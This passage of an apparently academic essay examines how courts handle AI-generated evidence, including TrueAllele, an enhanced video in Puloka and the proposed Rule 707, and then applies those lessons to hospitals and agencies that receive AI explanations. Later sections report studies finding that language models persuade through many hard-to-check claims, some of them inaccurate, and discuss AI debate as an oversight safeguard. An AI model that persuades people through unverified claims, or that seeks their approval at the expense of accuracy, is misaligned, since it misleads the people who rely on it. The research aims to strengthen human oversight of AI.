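New York's highest court, by contrast, upheld the conviction in *People v. Wakefield* (2022) even though the defense never got the source code for TrueAllele, the program that analyzed the DNA evidence. John Wakefield had been convicted of strangling a man with an amplifier cord. TrueAllele calculated that a match between Wakefield and DNA on the cord was 5.88 billion times more probable than a coincidence. The court found that TrueAllele was generally accepted, based on published validation studies, a state laboratory's own tests and approval by the state's forensic science commission.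 It also rejected the argument that Wakefield had been denied the chance to confront his real accuser, the program, because TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, had testified and faced cross-examination.

People with a stake in TrueAllele had written many of those studies. The majority acknowledged the concern but thought the other evidence of acceptance was enough. Judge Rivera disagreed and would have upheld the conviction only because the error was harmless. She had the better argument about acceptance, since developers who endorse their own product have an interest in its being accepted, much as bite-mark examiners do when they vouch for bite-mark analysis.

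Reading the code and testing the program catch different mistakes. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. At ten lines an hour, one person would need eight and a half working years to read it all, and might still not know how the program performs on a degraded mixture of DNA from four people. But someone reading the code may find an error that a validation study could easily miss because it appears only in rare conditions. In an earlier federal case in New York, a defense expert got access to the code of a different genotyping program and found that it sometimes dropped data without notifying the user.

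Researchers can also check a program's likelihood ratios without seeing its code. If the ratios are right, no more than one non-contributor in x should get a ratio of x or higher, because each such result is at least x times as probable for a contributor, and the probabilities for a contributor can't add up to more than 1. A laboratory could run the program on 100,000 people known not to have left the DNA and expect at most about 100 of them to get a ratio of 1,000 or more. If 2,000 did, the program would be badly overstating its evidence. Checking a figure like 5.88 billion this way would take many billions of comparisons, so beyond some point jurors are relying on the model rather than on any test of it. As with other DNA matches, the chance of a laboratory mistake would also limit the strength of the evidence long before it reached billions to one.

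### An enhanced video in Washington

Joshua Puloka was charged with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle in 2021 and claimed self-defense. A bystander had filmed part of the shooting on a phone. Puloka's lawyers hired a video editor, who sharpened the video with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program. The lawyers then asked to show jurors the result.

Ordinary editing software can brighten or enlarge a picture. An AI program like Topaz also adds detail, based on what similar videos usually look like. According to the prosecution's expert, the enhanced version had sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so at least fifteen of every sixteen had no counterpart in the phone's recording. A dark blur near somebody's hand might come out looking more like a gun, or less like one, because of how things look in other videos.

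In *State v. Puloka* (2024), the trial judge applied *Frye* and excluded a video enhanced with machine-learning software, mainly because forensic video analysts did not accept the method. The editor who enhanced the video had no forensic training and did not know which videos the software had been trained on. The defense could still show the original video.

The general acceptance test worked well here, since nobody had inspected the program and no study had validated it for this use. But Frye would also exclude an excellent new program, even though someone could easily test it by blurring sharp videos, enhancing the blurred copies and counting how often the program restored the original detail.

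In all three cases a human witness vouched for the software, so the judges could treat the dispute as one about expert testimony. Of these witnesses, the video editor was most like the technician with the facial recognition program, because he could operate Topaz but not explain how it worked.

### Proposed Rule 707

In May 2025 the drafting committee voted 8 to 1, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish a proposed rule for machine output offered without an expert, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The text appeared that August. Under the proposal, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would apply to a witness who said the same thing. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as an electronic scale.

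The committee chose a new rule because it had just amended Rule 702 in 2023, and because a section about machines would fit awkwardly into a rule for all experts. In testimony for a January hearing, published by U.S. Courts (2026), a critic objected that judges would have to adapt language written for human witnesses to models and algorithms. Capra, the committee's reporter, answered that a separate standard would be worse, because courts would then apply one test to a program when an expert relied on it and another to the same program when no expert did.

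The agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules mentions more than 70 written comments, of which Capra counted 59 that addressed Rule 707. Three supported it as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the text instead and put off any new publication until it had heard from technical experts. As Furman sets it out, the redraft works like this:

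- The proponent must show that the output meets the four requirements of Rule 702, which the redraft spells out instead of citing.
- The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. Only in exceptional circumstances may the judge accept other proof.
- The other side must get reasonable notice.
- The rule does not cover facts so well established that a judge can simply accept them, such as a distance on Google Maps.
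- "Artificial intelligence" means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people.

The new definition replaces "machine-generated" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It comes from a 2020 statute that Congress did not write for trials, and it may not fit them well. A spreadsheet that projects next year's sales makes a prediction, but lawyers for TrueAllele, which has caused far more litigation, could argue that their program does not, because it calculates how well two explanations fit a stain.

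The draft note that accompanies the text is more useful to a judge. It tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anybody has tested the system in similar conditions, what records the system keeps and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. Judges are also told to ask whether the opponent can get access, for example through a research license. Pickett's lawyers had to go to an appeals court for similar access.

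### Does a person have to explain the system?

The committee considered three versions of the redraft. One always required an expert to persuade the judge, another also required an expert at trial, and the third used the word "ordinarily". The members preferred the third, but they disagreed about whether good test results can replace an explanation.

Jurs and DeVito argue in *Machines Like Me* (2024) that an expert should trace how the system reached its conclusion, because Daubert requires courts to examine the method and not just the result. They say the explanation must match what the system did, be understandable to the listener and contain enough detail to justify the output. They describe a program that correctly identified pictures of horses, but did so by detecting a copyright tag that appeared only in those pictures.

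Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), would accept independent testing in place of an explanation. They cite the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather fly in an untested aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no explanation. But Feigenson and Carney think no published tests of generative AI are yet good enough to satisfy *Daubert*.

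The horse program relied on a copyright tag, so it would have failed when tested on another photographer's pictures. It is therefore a weaker argument against testing than it seems, and it shows that systems should be tested on material unlike what they learned from. A full explanation of the program would also have exposed the tag, but even the developers of the largest AI systems have no such explanation for them. An expert who must explain one anyway may give an understandable account that does not match what the system did. Jurors seem poorly placed to notice the mismatch, given that Gittings and colleagues' experiments can tell us little about whether a satisfying explanation is sound.

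Test results can mislead too if nobody connects them to the case. Suppose researchers try the facial recognition program on 10,000 pictures. It is wrong on 45 of the 9,000 clear ones and on 150 of the 1,000 dark, blurry ones. The overall error rate is

(45 + 150) / 10,000 = 2%,

but if the security camera filmed the suspect at night, the relevant figure is 15%. A certificate that gave the 2% would be accurate and would understate the risk more than sevenfold. An expert would be valuable here, less to describe the inside of the program than to say which tests resemble the case.

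The middle version therefore seems right about the judge's decision, although "exceptional circumstances" may be too strict for a system with a long record of independent testing. The draft note describes the requirements as ordinarily impossible to meet without an expert, but also allows "convincing validation tests and objective studies" as an alternative. For a system that nobody can explain, the 2025 note let the proponent rely on how developers trained it and on validation studies showing a low error rate. The 2026 note adds that an expert must present the evidence about training.

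The redraft helps jurors less. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, reads it as letting the expert give evidence to the judge in writing, as already happens at Daubert hearings. The jury might then hear the output from the technician and never see anyone who can answer questions about it. The note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a machine is reliable. The wording the committee tentatively approved in November 2025 also told jurors not to assume it is unreliable, but the redraft omits this. Given how the New Jersey eyewitness instructions performed, a one-sided warning could easily make jurors distrust good output along with bad.

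An opponent with access to the system can run it again, which is a better substitute for cross-examination and gives results any juror can understand. The defense could upload a second picture of the same suspect, or a picture of his brother, and show jurors what the system returns. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot. A New York judge entered the same question into Copilot several times and got different answers.

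### Scope, cost and need

Unusually, lawyers for plaintiffs and for corporate defendants both objected to the 2025 text. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), a plaintiffs' group, feared that judges would apply the rule to ordinary data, and observed that a mercury thermometer, one of the committee's examples of a simple instrument, does not generate anything by machine. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also thought "machine-generated" covered too much, but it worried mainly that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable output. Lawyers for Civil Justice wanted a presumption that machine-generated output can be admitted only through an expert.

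Capra replied that many critics had misread the draft. It covered only output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, not emails or routine data. Under current law a party can offer AI output without an expert, and the rule would require that party to prove more. He is right about the text, but if dozens of lawyers misread it, some judges will too.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that an exact copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But if an AI tool then searches the copy for patterns and identifies the defendant's key contacts, she would have the judge check that output as an analyst's work. Her distinction depends on whether the output copies data or interprets it. That is easier to see than whether a product contains AI, since many forensic tools mix AI with older technology, as the Justice Department pointed out.

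Experts are expensive, and the National Law Review reports fears that the rule would favor rich parties. A worker with a small claim might not be able to afford an expert to explain a program whose output supports her. But without the rule, the opposing party bears the expense. A defendant who faces an unexplained match has to find an expert to attack it, often without access to the system. Since prosecutors usually offer the forensic evidence in criminal trials, the rule would mostly move that cost to the party with more money.

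The Justice Department's strongest objection was that the problem has not yet arisen. Capra's own examples partly support it. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman mailed herself an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, and it led to the house of a man later convicted of embezzling mail. An appeals court accepted her testimony although she could not explain how AirTags work. She had first tested one by mailing it to her brother, and a location is very different from an expert's opinion. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), the existing rules were enough for the judge to exclude spreadsheets of decrypted messages, possibly made with AI, because the government's certificate did not show where they came from or whether they were accurate. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued St. Louis police, saying they had jailed him largely because of a false facial recognition match. No jury had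 heard the match as evidence against him, and Rule 707 would not have prevented his arrest.

Owens said that federal defenders are already seeing AI output offered without expert testimony, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed. Reported rulings would probably undercount such cases, because most criminal defendants plead guilty and no judge then examines the evidence. Still, the committee has few documented examples of jurors relying on an AI system's opinion that nobody could explain.

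### The Boston panels and Ontario's proposal

The committee held expert panels in Boston on October 15, 2026. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that panelists had trouble separating AI output from the ordinary use of software and that the committee appears split. Deepfakes raise the separate question of whether a recording is genuine. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) covers warnings about deepfakes from OpenAI and Meta.

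In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of Rule 707 more than three years from taking effect. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*). Meanwhile, Rule 701 already bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialized knowledge, so a judge could refuse to let the technician present a match that she cannot explain. But another judge could treat the same match as a computer record and admit it with a certificate.

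Ontario has moved faster. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's Attorney General a proposal on AI evidence in civil cases, which a member of the subcommittee that drafted it describes in Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The subcommittee had consulted lawyers in 2025 on a definition of AI, requirements for parties who offer AI-generated evidence, a procedure for challenging its authenticity, and conditions for AI output in expert reports. The Toronto Lawyers' Association replied, much as the Justice Department had, that existing law could deal with AI evidence.

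Under the Ontario framework, parties would have to disclose which AI system they used, how it was trained and what prompts they gave it, and the judge would then assess reliability. The proposals are less prone to the American gap because they cover both output offered directly and output in an expert's report. Parties can easily hand over prompts if somebody saved them, but they would struggle to disclose how a commercial system was trained, since they usually know no more about that than Puloka's video editor did.

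## What institutions that receive AI explanations can take from this

A hospital that receives a recommendation from an AI system can be in much the same position as a jury. Suppose the system recommends halving a patient's drug dose and gives a page of reasons about kidney function, body weight and other drugs. The staff on duty can read the page but can't verify most of it. A benefits agency may receive similar advice about a claim, or a company's board about a merger. They all have to decide how much weight to give a recommendation because they found its reasons convincing.

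### What it is worth to be convinced

Suppose, using invented figures, that the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Its explanation convinces staff in 85% of the cases where it is right and 75% of those where it is wrong. The hospital could also run an independent check, such as having a pharmacist work out the dose without seeing the system's answer. Suppose 85% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones pass this check.

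| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation convinces staff | 765 | 75 | 91% |
| Explanation does not convince staff | 135 | 25 | 84% |
| Answer passes the check | 765 | 10 | 98.7% |
| Answer fails the check | 135 | 90 | 60% |

Being convinced raises the probability that the recommendation is right from 90% to only 91%, while a passed check raises it to 98.7%. Right answers convince staff as often as they pass the check, so the whole difference comes from the wrong answers. In terms of Goldman's ratio, being convinced multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.75, or about 1.1, and a passed check multiplies them by 0.85/0.10, or 8.5. If better writing convinced staff 95% of the time whether the answer was right or wrong, being convinced would leave the probability at 90%.

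Staff who reject every answer that fails to convince them would throw out 135 right answers to avoid 25 wrong ones. An answer that fails this check is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the failure is a reason to look at the answer again rather than do the opposite of what it says.

The hospital most needs to know the 75% figure, which it can measure. Staff could record whether each explanation convinced them before they learn how the case turned out. After a few hundred cases, the hospital would know whether the AI was right more often when its explanation convinced them.

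### Explanations of wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans answered hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing an AI-generated answer. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. The average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so average ratings did not distinguish between them.

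People followed wrong answers more often than right ones partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. These rates therefore don't apply to ordinary questions, though the effect of adding an explanation may.

Links to sources worked better. When shown without an explanation, they lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. But when a wrong answer came with both links and an explanation, agreement went back up to 77%. The links alone helped even though people opened a source only about 28% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, also notes that few people inspect the sources.

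Participants did catch some bad explanations. They answered more accurately when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. This result fits Brewer's concession that a layperson can notice a flat contradiction.

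In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The extremely persuasive style had no additional effect, perhaps because people noticed the exaggeration.

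In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct advice in 75% of trials with an explanation and 70% without one. The paper counts this as support for its hypothesis that explanations improve reliance. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 38% of trials with an explanation and 40% without. The paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

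The best counterexample comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Adding an AI-written explanation raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. It also raised the share of wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. With explanations, people scored 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone. If the same rates held for a system that is right 90% of the time, a person's agreement after reading the explanation would raise the probability that the AI's answer is right from 90% to about 94% or more.

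Only 20 people saw each version, and the paper reports the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. But the result makes sense, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. Readers can learn from an explanation like that, but when an explanation relies on facts they can't look up, they mostly have to trust it. When Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles instead, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy, so having all the information on the page isn't enough if the steps are hard to check.

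An institution should not choose a format by asking staff which one they like. According to the literature review in *Is That Clear?* (2026), methods that make people deliberate can reduce their reliance on wrong advice even though people rate those methods less favorably.

### More claims, more persuasion

An AI system can also produce explanations meant mainly to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models persuaded people mostly by making many fact-checkable claims. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. For one version of GPT-4o, the same instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% under other instructions to 62%.

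The researchers also trained a model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Lawyers choose experts in much the same way, but only once per trial. In open models, selecting replies this way raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The false claims probably did not cause the increase in persuasion, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong.

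*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human typing speed and message length, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners could barely tell when claims were false. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was 0.05.

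Both studies measured political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, so neither shows that AI persuasion leads to wrong decisions. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. That fading would not help much at a hospital that acts on a recommendation within the hour. The finding about volume suggests an easy precaution, which is to limit an explanation to the three or four claims that matter most and check those.

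### Two AI systems and a lay judge

Some AI researchers have proposed a safeguard called AI debate, which closely resembles a trial. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Supporters hope that a false answer is easier to expose than to defend.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. The early result was encouraging because debate made weaker judges more accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. An expert who has read the medical records has a similar advantage over jurors who haven't.

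Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on 68 people, half of them skeptical of mainstream science on COVID-19. Participants judged whether COVID-19 claims were true, before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong position about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61% to 60%. When participants started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, they still had the right answer at the end in only 49% of sessions.

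The published counts show that hearing the lone adviser made the judges agree with it more often, but made their agreement a weaker sign that it was right. Before hearing the adviser, they already held its position in 62% of the sessions where it was right and 39% of those where it was wrong, a ratio of 1.6. Afterward, they agreed with it in 84% and 63% of those sessions, a ratio of 1.3. The judges could question the adviser, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep their agreement as informative as before.

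Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after they heard one advocate. The gain is real, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages fit a total of 92 answers, with 53 right after the debate, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but chance could easily explain that result. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate helped one and seemed to hurt another.

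Carro and colleagues also review earlier work in which the debaters had no hidden text, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The benefit seems to depend on the debaters knowing something useful that they can convey to the judge.

In each of these debates, one side argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, so the judge began with even odds. A hospital whose system is right 90% of the time begins with much better odds. If its staff are right 70% of the time after a debate, letting them overrule the system would make its decisions worse. A debate would still help identify which recommendations somebody should check.

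### Proof before explanation

Nobody has tested the courtroom safeguards together in a hospital, an agency or a boardroom. The claims about them below are inferences from the courts' experience, except where a proposal has a named author.

Before anyone reads an AI system's explanations, a hospital could require the vendor to show how often the system is wrong on patients like the hospital's, just as Rule 702 puts the burden on the proponent of expert testimony. The order matters because people seem to ask fewer questions after a good explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 71% of people had a follow-up question about a right answer when it came without an explanation, compared with 28% when it came with one.

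A simple rule shows how many test cases this takes. If a system makes no mistakes on n cases, its true error rate is probably below

3 / n,

because a system with a higher rate would get through n cases without a mistake less than about 5% of the time. A clean record on 300 cases therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below 1%, while a clean record on 30 supports only a claim that it is below 10%. If the hospital wants the 1% assurance for patients on dialysis, it needs 300 of them.

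The main drawback of testing an AI system locally is that somebody has to establish the right answer in every test case, and rare conditions may never supply enough cases. A strict rule requiring the test would also keep out good new systems, as Frye does with new methods, and patients would go without them in the meantime. But skipping the test is risky too. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, mention a model for predicting sepsis that Epic, a maker of hospital software, deployed and later withdrew after criticism of its poor performance. A local trial might have revealed the problem before the model disrupted anyone's care.

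### Records, including the discarded answers

The 3M case showed how much a saved prompt can reveal. Institutions have a further reason to keep records, because anyone can run an AI system again. Suppose a system wrongly approves a certain benefit claim in 20% of runs. If the runs are independent, a clerk who keeps trying will get an approval within five attempts with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

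An approval that took several tries would look the same in the file as one that came on the first. The agency should therefore keep the prompts, the documents the system received, the system's version, and every answer, including unused ones.

With those records, staff can also test an explanation. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, argue that an explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input affected the result, for instance by showing whether changing it would have changed the decision. If the page of reasons attributes the lower dose to poor kidney function, a nurse can enter normal kidney results and run the system again. If the recommended dose stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong about what produced it. The test requires no knowledge of pharmacology, but it shows only whether the explanation matches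 how the system reached its recommendation, not whether the rule it followed is a good one.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose holding AI systems, for now, to about the same standard of explanation as the law demands of people. That standard seems too lenient for fluent text that no one can verify. The researchers concede that people are notoriously inaccurate when explaining their own decisions afterward, and their paper predates chatbots that can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

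Complete records can threaten patients' privacy, and staff who expect a lawsuit may avoid creating them, as expert witnesses do. The institution also can't record what the vendor withholds. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues point out in *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) that developers choose which features of a system to document and may have a legal incentive not to learn about its harms. They propose giving the public a right to see such documents and contest them in court.

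### A critic who has to name the flaw

The experiments on opposing experts suggest that a critic who merely disagrees with an AI's recommendations will make staff distrust good and bad ones alike. Institutions should ask critics to say exactly what is wrong, what would show it, and how the recommendation would change. A nurse can check an objection like "The dose ignores the antibiotic she started on Tuesday," whereas "The model may not capture the full complexity of the patient" could be said of any patient.

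Even a good critic will raise many false alarms when most recommendations are right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a critic persuades staff to doubt 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Staff would then doubt 240 recommendations, of which 60 are wrong and 180 are right, so three in four successful objections would be mistaken. Staff should run the independent check on all 240 rather than treat an objection as proof that the recommendation is wrong.

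A critic should also be free to find nothing wrong. Levett and Kovera's jurors lost trust even when the opposing expert conceded that the study was valid, so it may be better for staff not to hear from a critic who has no specific objection.

### A reviewer whom neither side picked

In a hospital, the two sides are often the vendor and the patients, and the department that bought the system may want it to succeed nearly as much as the vendor does. Murrie and colleagues' experiment suggests that a reviewer hired by either could favor the employer without noticing. The hospital could instead have an outside body list qualified people and choose a reviewer from them by lot. The hospital should also ask Judge Pointer's second question, whether other qualified people could reasonably disagree.

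Such a review is slow and expensive, so it is better suited to deciding whether to adopt a system than to deciding on a single dose. Staff may also defer too much to a neutral reviewer, and the reviewer may become less neutral over time. Metcalf and colleagues warn that a regulator's judgments tend to drift toward the priorities of the companies it oversees. They propose letting the public hold the regulator to account as well.

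### Approving a system and checking an answer

Once a committee has approved a system, staff may treat each of its answers as approved, much as jurors may trust an expert more because a judge let her testify. But if an approved system is right 90% of the time, any particular answer could still be wrong.

Random audits only partly help with this. If an agency receives 10,000 recommendations a year, 1,000 of them wrong, and thoroughly checks 500 at random, it will find about 50 mistakes. That is enough to estimate the error rate at roughly 7% to 13%, but about 950 mistakes will go undetected. Checking every recommendation for 20 minutes would take more than 3,300 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. A sensible compromise is to audit at random to measure the error rate and to check every answer that could do serious or irreversible harm. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe a similar compromise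 in medicine, where new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but experienced doctors usually don't.

### Where the comparison with witnesses fails

An AI system is much easier to test than an expert witness. A hospital can run it on thousands of cases with known answers, while few experts have ever taken such a test. The result also applies to every copy of the same version, whereas a few firearms examiners were often wrong and their group's average did not show it. But a vendor can replace the model overnight, leaving the hospital with test results for a system it no longer uses.

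Training makes an AI system's explanations harder to trust than an expert witness's. An expert who testifies for twenty years might learn how a hundred juries reacted to her, while Hackenburg and colleagues trained their model of persuasion on 56,283 conversations. If a developer rewards a system for answers that people approve of, the system may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. People's satisfaction with an explanation would then lose whatever value it has as a sign of good evidence.

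An AI critic may also share the mistakes of the system it reviews, especially if both come from the same model. Suppose the independent check from the first example is another AI system, which passes 10% of wrong answers on its own but has the same blind spot as the first system in 30% of the wrong cases, and passes all of those. It then passes

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%

of wrong answers, and a passed check raises the probability to 95.4% instead of 98.7%. With a complete overlap it would pass every wrong answer, and a pass would make an answer slightly less likely to be right. Two human experts from one school can have the same problem, but it is probably worse for two copies of one model.

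Conditions can also change after the test. Mansi and colleagues note that machine learning systems commonly fail when conditions no longer resemble their training data, and cite the treatments authorized during the 2020 pandemic as an example of how quickly medicine changes. A human expert may miss such a change too, but she is more likely to know about the event that caused it.

Institutions have some advantages over juries. A hospital can postpone a decision, ask for another test, and learn later how the patient did, so it can build the track record that Goldman's novice lacks. Its staff also know far more medicine than jurors do, so they may do better than the lay participants in most of these experiments. But a hospital has no opposing party with a reason to look for mistakes, and a patient may never learn that software recommended her dose.

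Finally, an AI system takes no oath and pays no damages, so the consequences of its mistakes fall on people, and not always on those who could have prevented them. According to Mansi and colleagues, doctors are fully liable for harm from a hospital's own AI system when they make the final decision. They propose that explanations include information about the user's legal position, so that doctors know the legal consequences of accepting or rejecting a recommendation. This could help a doctor overrule a bad recommendation, but it could also lead her to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that under strict product liability, by contrast, someone injured by a poorly designed product can recover damages from its maker regardless of how the maker reached its design decision. Where that rule applies, the maker has a reason to test the product, however good its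 explanations are.
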